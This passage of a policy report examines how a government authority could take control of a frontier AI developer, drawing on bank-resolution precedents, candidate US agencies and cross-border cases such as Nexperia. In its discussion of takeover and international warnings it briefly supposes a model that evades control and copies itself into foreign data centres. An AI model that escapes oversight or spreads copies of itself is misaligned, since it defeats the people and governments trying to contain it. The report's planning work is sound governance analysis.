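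Most suitable engineers work for a developer or own shares in one. The authority would have to make its staff sell those shares and keep staff away from cases involving their former employers. The same applies to the chief executive, who cannot come straight from a rival. Clearances can take many months, so the authority would have to complete all this before a takeover.

The authority could practice when small AI companies fail, if bankruptcy courts asked it to secure the companies' models and customer data. It would learn how to find copies of models and data and change passwords in an unfamiliar company, though not how to handle a model that evades control.

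The table uses Anthropic's public filing to estimate the cash needed for a month, in billions of dollars. The company's recent computing costs are about $3.3 billion a month, and the payments due under its existing commitments average about $5.8 billion. For wages, the table assumes 5,000 employees at $1 million a year each, which is probably generous.

| Basis of the estimate | Computing and related payments | Staff | One month |
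|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in the third quarter of 2026 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Payments due in the year from October 2026 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.2 |

A rich developer would pay this itself. For an insolvent one, the law should base the borrowing limit on running costs, perhaps six months' worth, and collect some of the money beforehand. Thomas proposes funding an AI regulator through a charge on computing providers, which they would pass on to all their customers. A similar charge could finance a resolution fund. A 1% charge on Anthropic's commitments alone would raise about $700 million in a year.

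### The American candidates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, has the most relevant knowledge. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, enough to run Anthropic's computers for just over two hours. It hired and lost a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its safety findings, and former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this arrangement could bring it more influence and money, while others fear politicians will soften its findings.

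Commerce's export-control bureau has a legal power that CAISSI lacks, and used it against Fable 5 in June. But that power covers only who may receive a technology, and Mehta notes that neither body has a mandate to enforce anything after an AI incident. The bureau's investigators know how to trace an illegal shipment but have no experience keeping a hospital service running.

The Energy Department is stronger on people and equipment. Its national laboratories employ thousands of scientists with high clearances and run classified supercomputers. Its Nuclear Emergency Support Team keeps specialists ready to travel at short notice to a nuclear accident or threat, which is close to what an AI takeover requires. Contractors run most of the laboratories, which gives the laboratories more freedom over pay than an ordinary agency has. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests using a laboratory's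 special hiring and pay rules for AI inspections. Thomas objects that the department has no regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy. Those problems matter less for a body that takes over companies than for one that regulates them.

The Pentagon has more money and more security-cleared cyber specialists than any other candidate, but it also wants the models for its own use. It is still in a legal fight with Anthropic that began over limits on military use. If it ran a developer, it could drop such limits immediately, and many researchers would probably resign before it could do so.

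President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to the President and the White House chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Other members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force's announced job is to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead in AI, but Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its members could settle disputes between departments or speed up hiring, but they could not secure a computing cluster.

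| Candidate | People | Legal power over a developer | Money for a takeover | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | A small team of model testers | None | None; $10 million a year in all | Unstable leadership |
| Export-control bureau | Investigators and licensing officers | Can restrict who uses a model | None | No experience of running anything |
| Energy Department | Many cleared scientists | None designed for AI | Large budget, but no fund for this | No regulatory culture |
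| Pentagon | Many cleared cyber specialists | Purchasing and priority orders | The largest budget, for defence purposes | Wants to use the models |
| Super Intelligence Force | Senior officials | None announced | None announced | Under the President's direct control |
| New agency | Whoever it can recruit | Whatever Congress grants | Whatever Congress provides | Slow to build |

A new agency looks best in principle, since Congress could write its powers specifically for takeovers. Thomas warns that it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. The Single Resolution Board had full powers about eighteen months after the EU adopted the law creating it, but it could recruit people who already knew banks. The most practical arrangement is probably a small new authority with its own legal powers and fund, which borrows security-cleared staff and computers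 from the Energy Department and has CAISSI do its testing. The agreements for borrowing staff would have to specify who commands them during a takeover.

Neither Britain nor the European Union has an authority with everything it would need to take over an AI developer. The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and long experience of testing frontier models. But it is part of a government department, has no statutory powers of its own and depends on developers to give it access. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it cannot appoint new managers, and it has never run a computing cluster for another company's customers.

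### The regulators proposed in 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would build up the American testing centre and then require the most capable models to go through its evaluation before public release. The centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as the centre's capacity to finish evaluations on time. OpenAI's plan would supply some of what a takeover needs by letting the centre hire quickly at competitive pay, bring in researchers temporarily and use classified computers, but it gives officials no power to take over a developer.

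Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. According to Khan, the government would test models under a system based on aviation safety, and could block or reverse the release of any that failed. The proposal does not appear to let the government take over a developer, just as an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft but does not take over the airline.

Google, its AI chief Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Bessent all favoured versions of the FINRA model of supervised self-regulation. In Thomas's detailed version, all frontier developers would have to join, and the body would test both the models they release and those they use only internally. Its staff could order extra testing or closer monitoring, while the supervising agency would handle suspensions and large fines. Independent members would hold a small majority on the board, and only the board could remove them.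 Congress would have to make the rules binding, but Thomas thinks the President could start a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act.

A private regulator modeled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, could not carry out a takeover. Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that a public agency must keep any power to suspend a model or shut a developer out of the market, because the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand coercive powers to private parties. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the case. Replacing a company's managers is more drastic than expelling the company. When a broker fails, a separate corporation that protects brokers' customers, not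 FINRA, asks a court to appoint a trustee to wind it up.

The emergency power proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closest to a takeover. Senior officials in offices named by the statute could order a developer to stop training a model, stop using it internally or recall it. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. But the developer's existing managers would carry out the order, so it would do little if they defied it or had lost control of the model.

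Congress considered several bills but had gone no further. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send in auditors and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. Federal courts would have had a role in blocking unsafe models, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan. Trump suggested that existing powers were enough. The talks had stalled by late September, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). A Republican objection blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026).

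Other legislators wanted new institutions. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna called for a new agency and for certification of new models, as Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). In June, the House science committee approved a more modest bill that would give the testing centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

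Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who pressed for a vote on their own AI bill in September (Solender, 2026), had a year earlier introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, one of the few bills to mention nationalization. It would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme. It would also ask the department for options for dealing with superintelligence, possibly including nationalization, but would not give it the power to take over a developer. New Consensus's proposed "FDIC-Tech" would have that power, but only over a developer that was failing.

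### Independence and political control

The designers of such an authority must decide how much power elected politicians should have over it. The case for independence is that politicians might be tempted to misuse control of an AI developer. A president could use it to punish a company that had refused a government contract, or to change what a popular chatbot tells voters. Politicians may also delay a justified takeover because a developer is popular or has rich investors. CAISSI's unexplained silence shows how easily a government can lose a source of inconvenient findings.

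The case for political control is that nobody elected the experts. Taking over one of the country's most valuable companies would affect jobs, defence and perhaps an election, and voters should be able to punish whoever orders it. Experts can also be biased, particularly if they used to work for the developers and hope to return. OpenAI argues in its blueprint that elected governments should decide how society handles these risks, but it would let developers decide whether to release each model.

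Bank law divides the decision between expert boards and politicians. The Treasury Secretary under Title II and the European Commission in the euro area can reject a takeover that expert boards have proposed. The Bank of England needs the Treasury's consent when public money is at risk. Politicians are not supposed to start a takeover alone in any of these systems. This division seems right for AI as well, provided that a politician who refuses a takeover must give written reasons by a deadline.

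Requiring several approvals protects a company only if the people giving them are independent of one another. Thomas writes that since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the President's power to dismiss officials, no American agency is truly independent. A president who can dismiss the members of both boards can probably get both approvals. A private board like the one Thomas proposes would be harder for a president to control, but it could not lawfully order a takeover.

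Congress might combine a private board with a public authority by requiring the board to confirm that a model was dangerous before the authority could act. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld tobacco rules that applied only if two thirds of the growers who voted approved them. The decision suggests that private consent can be a condition for using a public power. The board would still need strict rules to stop rival developers from voting for each other's removal.

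**Court review** needs a default for when the judge does not rule in time. Under Title II, the takeover goes ahead after 24 hours. Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the emergency order stays in force while the court considers it but eventually lapses. For a solvent AI developer, the default should depend on what the order does. An order to keep a dangerous model switched off should continue until the judge decides, since the company can turn the model on again later. New managers should not take charge until the judge has approved them, because researchers who resign in the first week may never come back.

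**Time limits** can apply to the law as well as to a single takeover. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that its whole scheme expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. Legislators would then have a regular chance to remove an authority that had abused its powers, but a developer's lobbyists could also press them to remove one that had used its powers well.

**Purpose limits** would confine the authority to containing the danger and keeping essential services running. Political motives are hard to prove in court, so the law should ban specific acts. An official could not give the model weights to another agency, offer the models for military or police work that the company had refused, change the models' answers on political subjects, or search customers' data for anything unrelated to the danger.

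Somebody must also be able to enforce these limits, but a company under state control cannot easily sue the state, because the official chooses its lawyers. Courts rejected some claims by shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because the 2008 law had transferred to the regulator the shareholders' right to sue on the companies' behalf. An AI law should leave that right with the owners and let them pay for the case out of the developer's funds.

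## Takeovers that cross borders

A well-staffed AI authority might replace an American developer's managers in a morning, but its legal powers would end at the border. A data-centre operator abroad might wait for a local court's approval before obeying, or its government might forbid it to obey. Banking authorities faced this problem in 2008 and have since developed ways to act together.

### Lehman's cash and the division of Fortis

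Each evening, Lehman Brothers' subsidiaries sent their spare cash to a central treasury in New York, which sent back what they needed the next day. On 15 September 2008 the parent filed for bankruptcy. The London arm, cut off from its cash, entered administration, a British insolvency procedure, before eight that morning. Its administrators, from the accountancy firm PwC, asked a court to order the return of $8 billion that had gone to New York, according to *PWC sues Lehman Bros over European funds removal*. Also on 15 September, Japan's financial regulator stopped Lehman from taking the remaining assets out of its Japanese unit.

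Each of these officials was protecting local creditors, as the law required, while clients elsewhere had to wait. In November the High Court in London dismissed an application by four American investment funds, according to Morrison & Foerster's *Collateral Trapped Is Collateral Damage* (2008). The London arm eventually satisfied all its creditors, but the administration lasted 17 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lehman’s London Arm to Close, 17 Years and £28 Billion Later* (2025), so creditors could not get their money when they needed it.

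Friendly governments can break up a company along national lines too. On 28 September 2008, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put €11.2 billion into Fortis, a bank that operated in all three countries. Customers kept withdrawing money, and five days later the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion. The Basel Committee (2009), which sets international standards for banks, found that governments act separately partly because financial responsibility is national. A minister who spends public money on foreign depositors has to explain it to voters at home.

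### Crisis management groups

Each of the world's most systemically important banks now has a crisis management group. It includes the home authority, from the country where the parent is based, and the main host authorities, from countries where the bank does a lot of business. The members sign a cooperation agreement for that bank, setting out who does what and what information they will share, but it generally creates no legal duty to help. They discuss the resolution plan and the obstacles to it, and some run simulated crises together.

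Credit Suisse's crisis management group has faced the most serious test so far. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, began intensive meetings with the other members in the summer of 2022, according to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). It explained the order it would issue, using English translations of unfinished German documents, and agreed a timetable with them. They received near-final drafts on Saturday 18 March 2023. The Swiss government chose a merger with UBS instead of resolution, but the host authorities later told the FSB that they had been ready to support a resolution.

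The membership was incomplete when the trouble started. FINMA did not invite the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and New York's state banking regulator until November 2022, and the SEC took some time to join because its commissioners had to approve the terms.

Many countries are left out of crisis management groups, even where a bank that is small by global standards matters a great deal locally. An FSB survey found that few authorities outside the groups had used an agreed procedure for assessing how important a foreign bank was to their own country. Authorities that had set up contacts before a crisis received better information during it. Time zones also matter, because Asian markets open first on Monday and officials there may have to explain a decision that Europeans made on Sunday night. But adding members to a group makes leaks more likely, and members may speak less freely.

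### How a foreign takeover gains legal force

For a state's takeover to change who owns a company's property abroad, the host country has to recognize the takeover, which means treating it as valid under local law. Cooperation between officials is not enough by itself.

Britain's Banking Act 2009 requires the Bank of England to decide whether to recognize a foreign bank resolution, wholly or in part, with the Treasury's approval. It can refuse if recognition would threaten British financial stability, cost the public a significant amount or treat British creditors worse than similar foreign ones. It can also refuse if it needs to deal with the bank's British branch separately, or if recognition would breach human rights law.

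Inside the European Union, a home authority's measures for a bank take effect in every member state. When a country outside the EU resolves a bank, the EU authorities concerned try to decide jointly whether to recognise the resolution, and each decides for its own country if they cannot agree. The grounds for refusal resemble Britain's. In many contracts governed by non-EU law, European banks must also include a clause in which the creditor agrees to accept a bail-in.

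The United States has no statute specifically for recognizing foreign bank resolutions. Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code lets American courts recognize foreign insolvency proceedings, but it excludes foreign banks with a branch or agency in the country. A court may still defer to the foreign authority as a courtesy between nations, but nobody can be sure in advance that it will. The branch's American regulator can also seize the branch's assets.

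An AI authority probably could not use any of these procedures to take over a solvent developer. The British and European rules apply to banks and similar financial firms, while Chapter 15 and its foreign counterparts apply to proceedings connected with insolvency or debt. Courts are also generally reluctant to enforce a foreign state's seizure of property outside that state's territory. An AI law would therefore need matching laws abroad, or at least contract clauses like those Lowick agreed with the Norwegian data centre.

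### The American obstacle to a Swiss bail-in

Preparations for resolving Credit Suisse revealed an obstacle outside bank resolution law, in US securities law. American investors held a significant portion of the bonds that FINMA would have converted into shares. SEC staff considered that exchange a sale of securities, so the bank would have had to register the new shares or qualify for an exemption. Registration requires a prospectus and audited accounts, which a bank cannot produce over a weekend.

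The most likely exemption applies when a company exchanges its own securities with existing holders and doesn't pay anyone to solicit the exchange. But the SEC would not confirm in advance that Credit Suisse qualified, so the bank had to rely on its lawyers' opinion. It would also have needed to publish accurate figures quickly to comply with anti-fraud rules.

Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. bankregblog's *Are the U.S. Securities Laws Really an Impediment to a Bank Bail-In?* recounts a meeting of an FDIC advisory committee later in 2023. Richard Herring, a finance professor, wondered how useful bail-in debt was if authorities had to negotiate with securities regulators every time. The banking lawyer Rodge Cohen thought the SEC could easily solve the problem with an exemption or a "no-action letter", in which its staff say they would not recommend enforcement. Sheila Bair,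 a former FDIC chair, said that if the bonds could not be converted, they should not count towards a bank's loss-absorbing requirement.

The SEC's staff eventually took Cohen's second route. In April 2026 they sent a no-action letter to the Bank of England, whose bail-in gives bondholders temporary certificates before they receive shares. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the letter seems to depend on investors being unable to trade those certificates, so it may not help countries that allow trading. According to freewritings.law (2026), the staff sent a similar letter in July for UBS, whose bonds would turn directly into shares. UBS would still need a lawyer's opinion that the exemption applied.

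SEC chairman Paul Atkins has told the staff to draft a general exemption for foreign bank bail-ins. The FSB has set up a task force on carrying out bail-ins across borders, and the chair of its steering group named the remaining obstacles as a priority for 2026 (FSB (2026)).

Cohen was probably right that the fix was simple, but the first letter came two and a half years after the FSB's report, even though the governments involved wanted to cooperate. AI authorities should expect similar surprises. For example, an American official might need an export licence to send a dangerous model's weights to British testers, and might break privacy law by copying a hospital customer's records from a European server.

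### Nexperia

The Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia in 2025 shows what can happen when the host country does not want to cooperate. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It is based in the Netherlands and makes many of its wafers, the discs that chips are cut from, in Germany and Britain. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that cuts and packages the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was running Nexperia when the government intervened.

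On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. He feared that technology and production capacity would leave Europe. For a year, Nexperia would need his permission to move assets or make certain other major decisions, though ordinary production could continue. Separately, some of Nexperia's executives went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes. In early October the court suspended Zhang and gave an independent administrator control of nearly all the shares.

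China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting. Carmakers began to run short of parts, and Honda cut production. The Chinese unit told its staff they could disregard instructions from the Netherlands. Late in October the Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the unit had not met its payment terms.

China began allowing exports for civilian use in early November, after a meeting between President Trump and President Xi. On 19 November Karremans suspended the order as a gesture of goodwill. Zhang did not get his job back, because the court's measures did not depend on the minister's order. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run.

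The company has been split in practice ever since. The Chinese side found other sources of wafers and resumed work in Dongguan. In July 2026 the two governments agreed to encourage a settlement through consultation (Wang, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, 2026), but the lawsuits continued. Wingtech had brought a claim in Guangdong that it provisionally valued at about €1 billion (EconoTimes, *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court*, 2026). By September a court in Dongguan had frozen about $300 million of assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle*, 2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech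 to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

In November the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to withdraw certain claims from a Chinese court. Wingtech plans to contest the ruling, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026). The court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. The officials deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

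The Dutch kept control of the head office but lost control of the plant that finished most of the chips. An American authority would usually face friendlier hosts than the Dutch did, because China was defending a Chinese owner as well as a Chinese factory. But an AI developer would be harder to hold together. Head office could pressure the Dongguan plant for a while by withholding the wafers it needed, whereas a foreign data centre that already has a copy of the weights needs only chips and electricity to keep running the model.

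### What AI developers have abroad

Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have staff there and in several other foreign cities. Some of these staff may hold passwords, or know things about a dangerous model that nobody at headquarters knows. An American official could give them instructions through the company, but local law would govern whether the company could dismiss them or search their messages.

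Cloud companies keep working copies of model weights in many countries to give customers quick answers and help them meet local data rules. Amazon has run Anthropic's models in Frankfurt and Tokyo. If an American authority ordered Amazon to cut off a model, the company could probably do so worldwide from the United States, unless a foreign court ordered it to keep serving local customers. An American order would be harder to enforce at a locally owned data centre. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a very large one in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build.

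Foreign investors also have money at stake. SoftBank of Japan and Abu Dhabi's MGX have invested in OpenAI, and Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic. They could ask their governments to protest, and some might bring treaty claims, as British Steel's Chinese owner has begun to do.

Foreign governments are customers too. Britain's Ministry of Justice arranged in 2025 to give ChatGPT to 2,500 staff, and Estonia decided to provide a version for secondary schools. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 showed that the US government could cut off such customers with a single letter.

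### What each country would want

Given these interests, countries can be sorted by what they contribute to a developer or need from it. The table is illustrative, and one country can have several roles. Britain, for example, hosts Google DeepMind staff and also uses American models.

| Role | What it controls | What it would want from an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Home, where the parent company is | The managers and the company's legal structure | Immediate obedience abroad, and secrecy until the takeover begins |
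| Host of staff | Offices, employment law and access to the people there | Early access to the evidence, fair treatment of staff, and a voice in whether to restart the model |
| Host of computing power | Buildings, electricity and copies of the weights | Payment of outstanding bills, and proof that every other country has switched off its copies |
| Dependent user | Usually nothing the developer needs | Warning, a safe substitute, and a promise not to use the cut-off as political pressure |

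The country that hosts the computing power has the greatest ability to wreck a takeover, and it might suspect that the home government was calling a model dangerous in order to keep it for itself. The Fable 5 directive, which applied only to foreigners, would strengthen that suspicion. The home country should therefore have to switch off its own copies when hosts switch off theirs, including any that its military or intelligence services use, and let hosts verify that it has done so. Governments would find this hard to accept, but without it a host would have good reason to keep its copy running.

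Foreign users who depend on the developer's models have little to bargain with, like the small countries left out of banks' crisis management groups. The home country could still promise to keep an older model running for foreign hospitals on the same terms as for domestic ones. This would cost little if the developer had already prepared a separate service, and it would give foreign governments less reason to oppose the takeover.

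### From safety institutes to crisis groups

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They have tested models together, and in December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Separately, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024.

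The network could supply part of what a crisis group needs. Officials in different countries would respond faster to a dangerous finding if their own experts had already agreed on the tests and on what counts as a bad result. But most of the institutes only do research and testing, and cannot give orders to a data centre. And because the network covers AI in general, its members have no reason to know where a particular company keeps its weights.

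It would make more sense for each frontier developer to have its own group, as banks do. The home authority would lead the group, and each important host country would send a tester from its institute and an official with the power to issue orders. The group for a developer with staff in Britain and servers in Norway and Japan might have only four member countries. Each group should include export-control and privacy officials from the start, because regulatory approvals can take a long time, as the SEC's late arrival in Credit Suisse's group showed.

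The members could run the timed shutdown exercise suggested earlier for a single developer, but in every host country at once, starting at 3 a.m. in one of them. They would need to share a phone number and a way to prove that an order was genuine. Only the host country would need to know the exact location of the servers on its territory, which would limit what a spy in one government could learn about the others.

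### What allies could agree, and what the United States and China could

Allies could go beyond a cooperation agreement and pass matching laws that treat an order to stop a model differently from an order to transfer control of a company. A host country would carry out a stop order at once, and its courts would review it within a few days. After a transfer order, the new managers would need a host court's approval before selling local property or dismissing local staff, and the court could refuse only on limited grounds like those in Britain's Banking Act. The agreement should also settle who pays for electricity and customers' losses, because otherwise each government has a reason to protect its own side first, as in 2008.

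The United States and China would not let each other take over their AI companies or inspect their models' weights, and neither would readily trust the other's finding that a model was dangerous. They could more plausibly agree to warn each other of an emergency. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A similar agreement on AI might cover a model that was copying itself to machines in the other country. The warning would include enough technical detail to find and block the copies, but not the weights.

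Even a warning would be difficult to send, because it would reveal that the sender had a model capable of breaking into foreign networks and had lost control of it. The receiver might also try to capture a copy instead of deleting it. An official in Washington would be tempted to say nothing and hope to contain the problem alone. But if copies were already running in Chinese data centres, only China could switch them off, and they could attack targets in either country. The two governments could at least agree in advance on whom to call and what the first message should contain.

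## How resolution plans fared when banks failed

All this preparation does little good if officials set it aside when a firm fails. They largely did so in March 2023, when depositors fled Silicon Valley Bank in California and then Credit Suisse in Switzerland. Resolution went better at three smaller European banks, although officials had to improvise there too.

### Silicon Valley Bank, day by day

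Silicon Valley Bank filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC in December 2022. In passages that Zhang quotes, the bank called its failure unlikely and offered the FDIC several ways to sell it, whole or in parts. The FDIC takes about four months to review a plan, so its staff were still reading this one when the bank failed. According to the FDIC's inspector general, the plan named no likely buyers and did not say how much cash the bank would need in a crisis. If the FDIC had not suspended the filing requirement in 2018, the bank would probably have filed its first plan in 2019.

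On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities, at an after-tax loss of about $1.8 billion, and wanted to raise capital. Its share price fell 60% on Thursday. Many of its customers were technology companies and their investors, who followed the same news online and had accounts at other banks. They withdrew more than $40 billion that day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday morning, according to the FSB. The FDIC's model timeline allowed up to 90 days for final preparations before a failure, but the FDIC had one day because it learned only on Thursday that the bank might fail. Its division for closing failed banks first got access to the plan that same day.

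California's regulator closed the bank on Friday and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC moved the insured deposits into a temporary bank and promised uninsured depositors an advance on their money within a week. More than 90% of the deposits were uninsured, so customers could not withdraw most of the money.

On Sunday, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which could not have paid its depositors on Monday. To stop the run from spreading, the Treasury Secretary approved an exception to the rule that the FDIC must choose the cheapest option for its insurance fund. The exception let the FDIC protect every depositor at both banks. The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans of up to a year against safe bonds. It valued the bonds at face value, although many were worth less because interest rates had risen.

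A bridge bank took over all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, and on 26 March First Citizens agreed to buy its deposits and loans. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion, while in most recent years all bank failures together had cost it $1 billion or less. The FDIC attributed about $14.2 billion of the cost to protecting uninsured deposits, and the law requires other banks to repay that part through a special levy.

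Zhang's claim that American regulators threw out the resolution playbook seems too strong. The shareholders lost their investment, the FDIC removed the directors and most of the senior managers, and another bank bought most of the business, roughly as planned. Regulators did abandon the idea that large depositors should share the losses. Zhang suggests that the FDIC could have used Title II instead, but Title II excludes insured banks. The FDIC could have used it only on the parent company, and the run was on the bank.

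In a speech republished by Compliance Alliance, Travis Hill describes how both bridge banks kept losing deposits and value in the two weeks before the sale. This helps explain why the FDIC now prefers a weekend sale.

### Credit Suisse

Swiss officials had much more time to prepare. In 2022 FINMA called Credit Suisse's emergency plans "effective and ready to implement", though some work on valuation and restructuring remained. FINMA's *Resolution report 2023* (2023), which covers 2022, found that the bank had made further progress. In October 2022, customers withdrew up to CHF 15 billion a day, and Credit Suisse paid them without help from the central bank. FINMA then began preparing a resolution in detail and eventually needed only five days' notice to carry one out.

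A second run on Credit Suisse began on Wednesday 15 March 2023, after the American bank failures, a delay to its annual report and a large shareholder's public refusal to invest more. Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for up to CHF 50 billion that day.

By Sunday the resolution was ready. It would have wiped out the shareholders, converted more than CHF 50 billion of bonds into shares and replaced the managers. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times the usual requirement. The government chose a sale to UBS outside resolution, and used an emergency decree to deny both banks' shareholders a vote. It supported the sale with new loans and guarantees:

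- the Swiss National Bank offered the two banks CHF 100 billion without collateral, on condition that it would rank ahead of other creditors in a bankruptcy;
- it offered Credit Suisse up to CHF 100 billion more, with a guarantee from the state;
- the state promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion.

FINMA also ordered the bond write-off that investors are still fighting in court. Credit Suisse repaid the state-guaranteed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August. Taxpayers lost nothing on either, though they carried a large risk for several months.

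Officals gave several reasons for not using the plan. Converting so many bonds into shares could have spread the panic, and the conversion might have gone wrong. Customers might not have trusted Credit Suisse as a standalone bank, even with more capital. FINMA (2023) described the takeover as the fastest way to stabilize the situation and the less risky option. The finance minister, quoted by Gould, said the plan was legally possible but "the economic damage would be considerable".

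The doubt about whether customers would return is the most convincing of these reasons. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements the whole time customers were leaving, so it is not at all clear that more capital would have brought them back.

The danger of a wider panic when Credit Suisse failed is hard to judge. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the bank's merger with UBS had helped prevent a global financial crisis (Wenger, 2025, *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle*). An expert group whose report the Swiss Federal Department of Finance published was less sure, and most of the people it interviewed thought the risk considerably less serious than the central bank and the finance ministry did. Large investors also told the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that they had expected Credit Suisse to be put into resolution.

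Another weakness was that officials had planned only a bail-in, because they thought Credit Suisse too large and complicated to sell whole during a resolution. When UBS turned out to be available as a buyer, they had no resolution plan for the sale. Switzerland cannot count on a merger if UBS gets into trouble, because there is no other large Swiss bank to merge it with, as the expert group warned in finews.asia's *Financial Market Experts Want Finma to Have More Power*.

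### Three resolutions that worked

Banco Popular was a Spanish bank with about €147 billion of assets, many of them bad property loans. By 6 June 2017 it was running out of cash, and the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail. Overnight, the Single Resolution Board wiped out its shareholders and the holders of about €2 billion of junior bonds, and sold the bank to Santander for one euro. Branches opened as usual the next morning. The Board's resolution plan had favoured a bail-in, but a bail-in would not have supplied cash by that morning.

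Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Sberbank Europe, the Vienna-based arm of Russia's largest bank, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Single Resolution Board suspended most payments for two days while it looked for buyers, then sold the Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries to local banks. The Austrian parent went through ordinary national procedures instead of resolution.

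Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary, with assets of about £11.6 billion, lost roughly 30% of its deposits in five or six hours on Friday 10 March 2023. The Bank of England had always planned to put the subsidiary through an insolvency procedure if it failed, because it provided no critical functions. It announced this plan on Friday but said new information could change the plan. The announcement in effect started an auction. By Monday morning the Bank of England had used its resolution powers to write off the subsidiary's junior debt and sell its shares to HSBC for £1.

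| Bank | What officials did | Buyer | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banco Popular | Wrote off shares and junior bonds and sold the whole bank | Santander | No state guarantee |
| Sberbank Europe | Suspended payments and sold two subsidiaries | Two local banks | No state guarantee |
| Silicon Valley Bank UK | Wrote off junior debt and sold all the shares | HSBC | An exemption from some ring-fencing rules |
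| Silicon Valley Bank | Protected all depositors and ran a bridge bank | First Citizens | About $20 billion from the insurance fund |
| Credit Suisse | Arranged a merger outside resolution | UBS | Central bank loans and state guarantees |

In the three successful cases, the authority found healthy buyers within days, and the buyers needed no state guarantee to take on the failed business. Officials treated their plans as a starting point, and at Banco Popular and the British subsidiary they used a different tool from the one they had planned.

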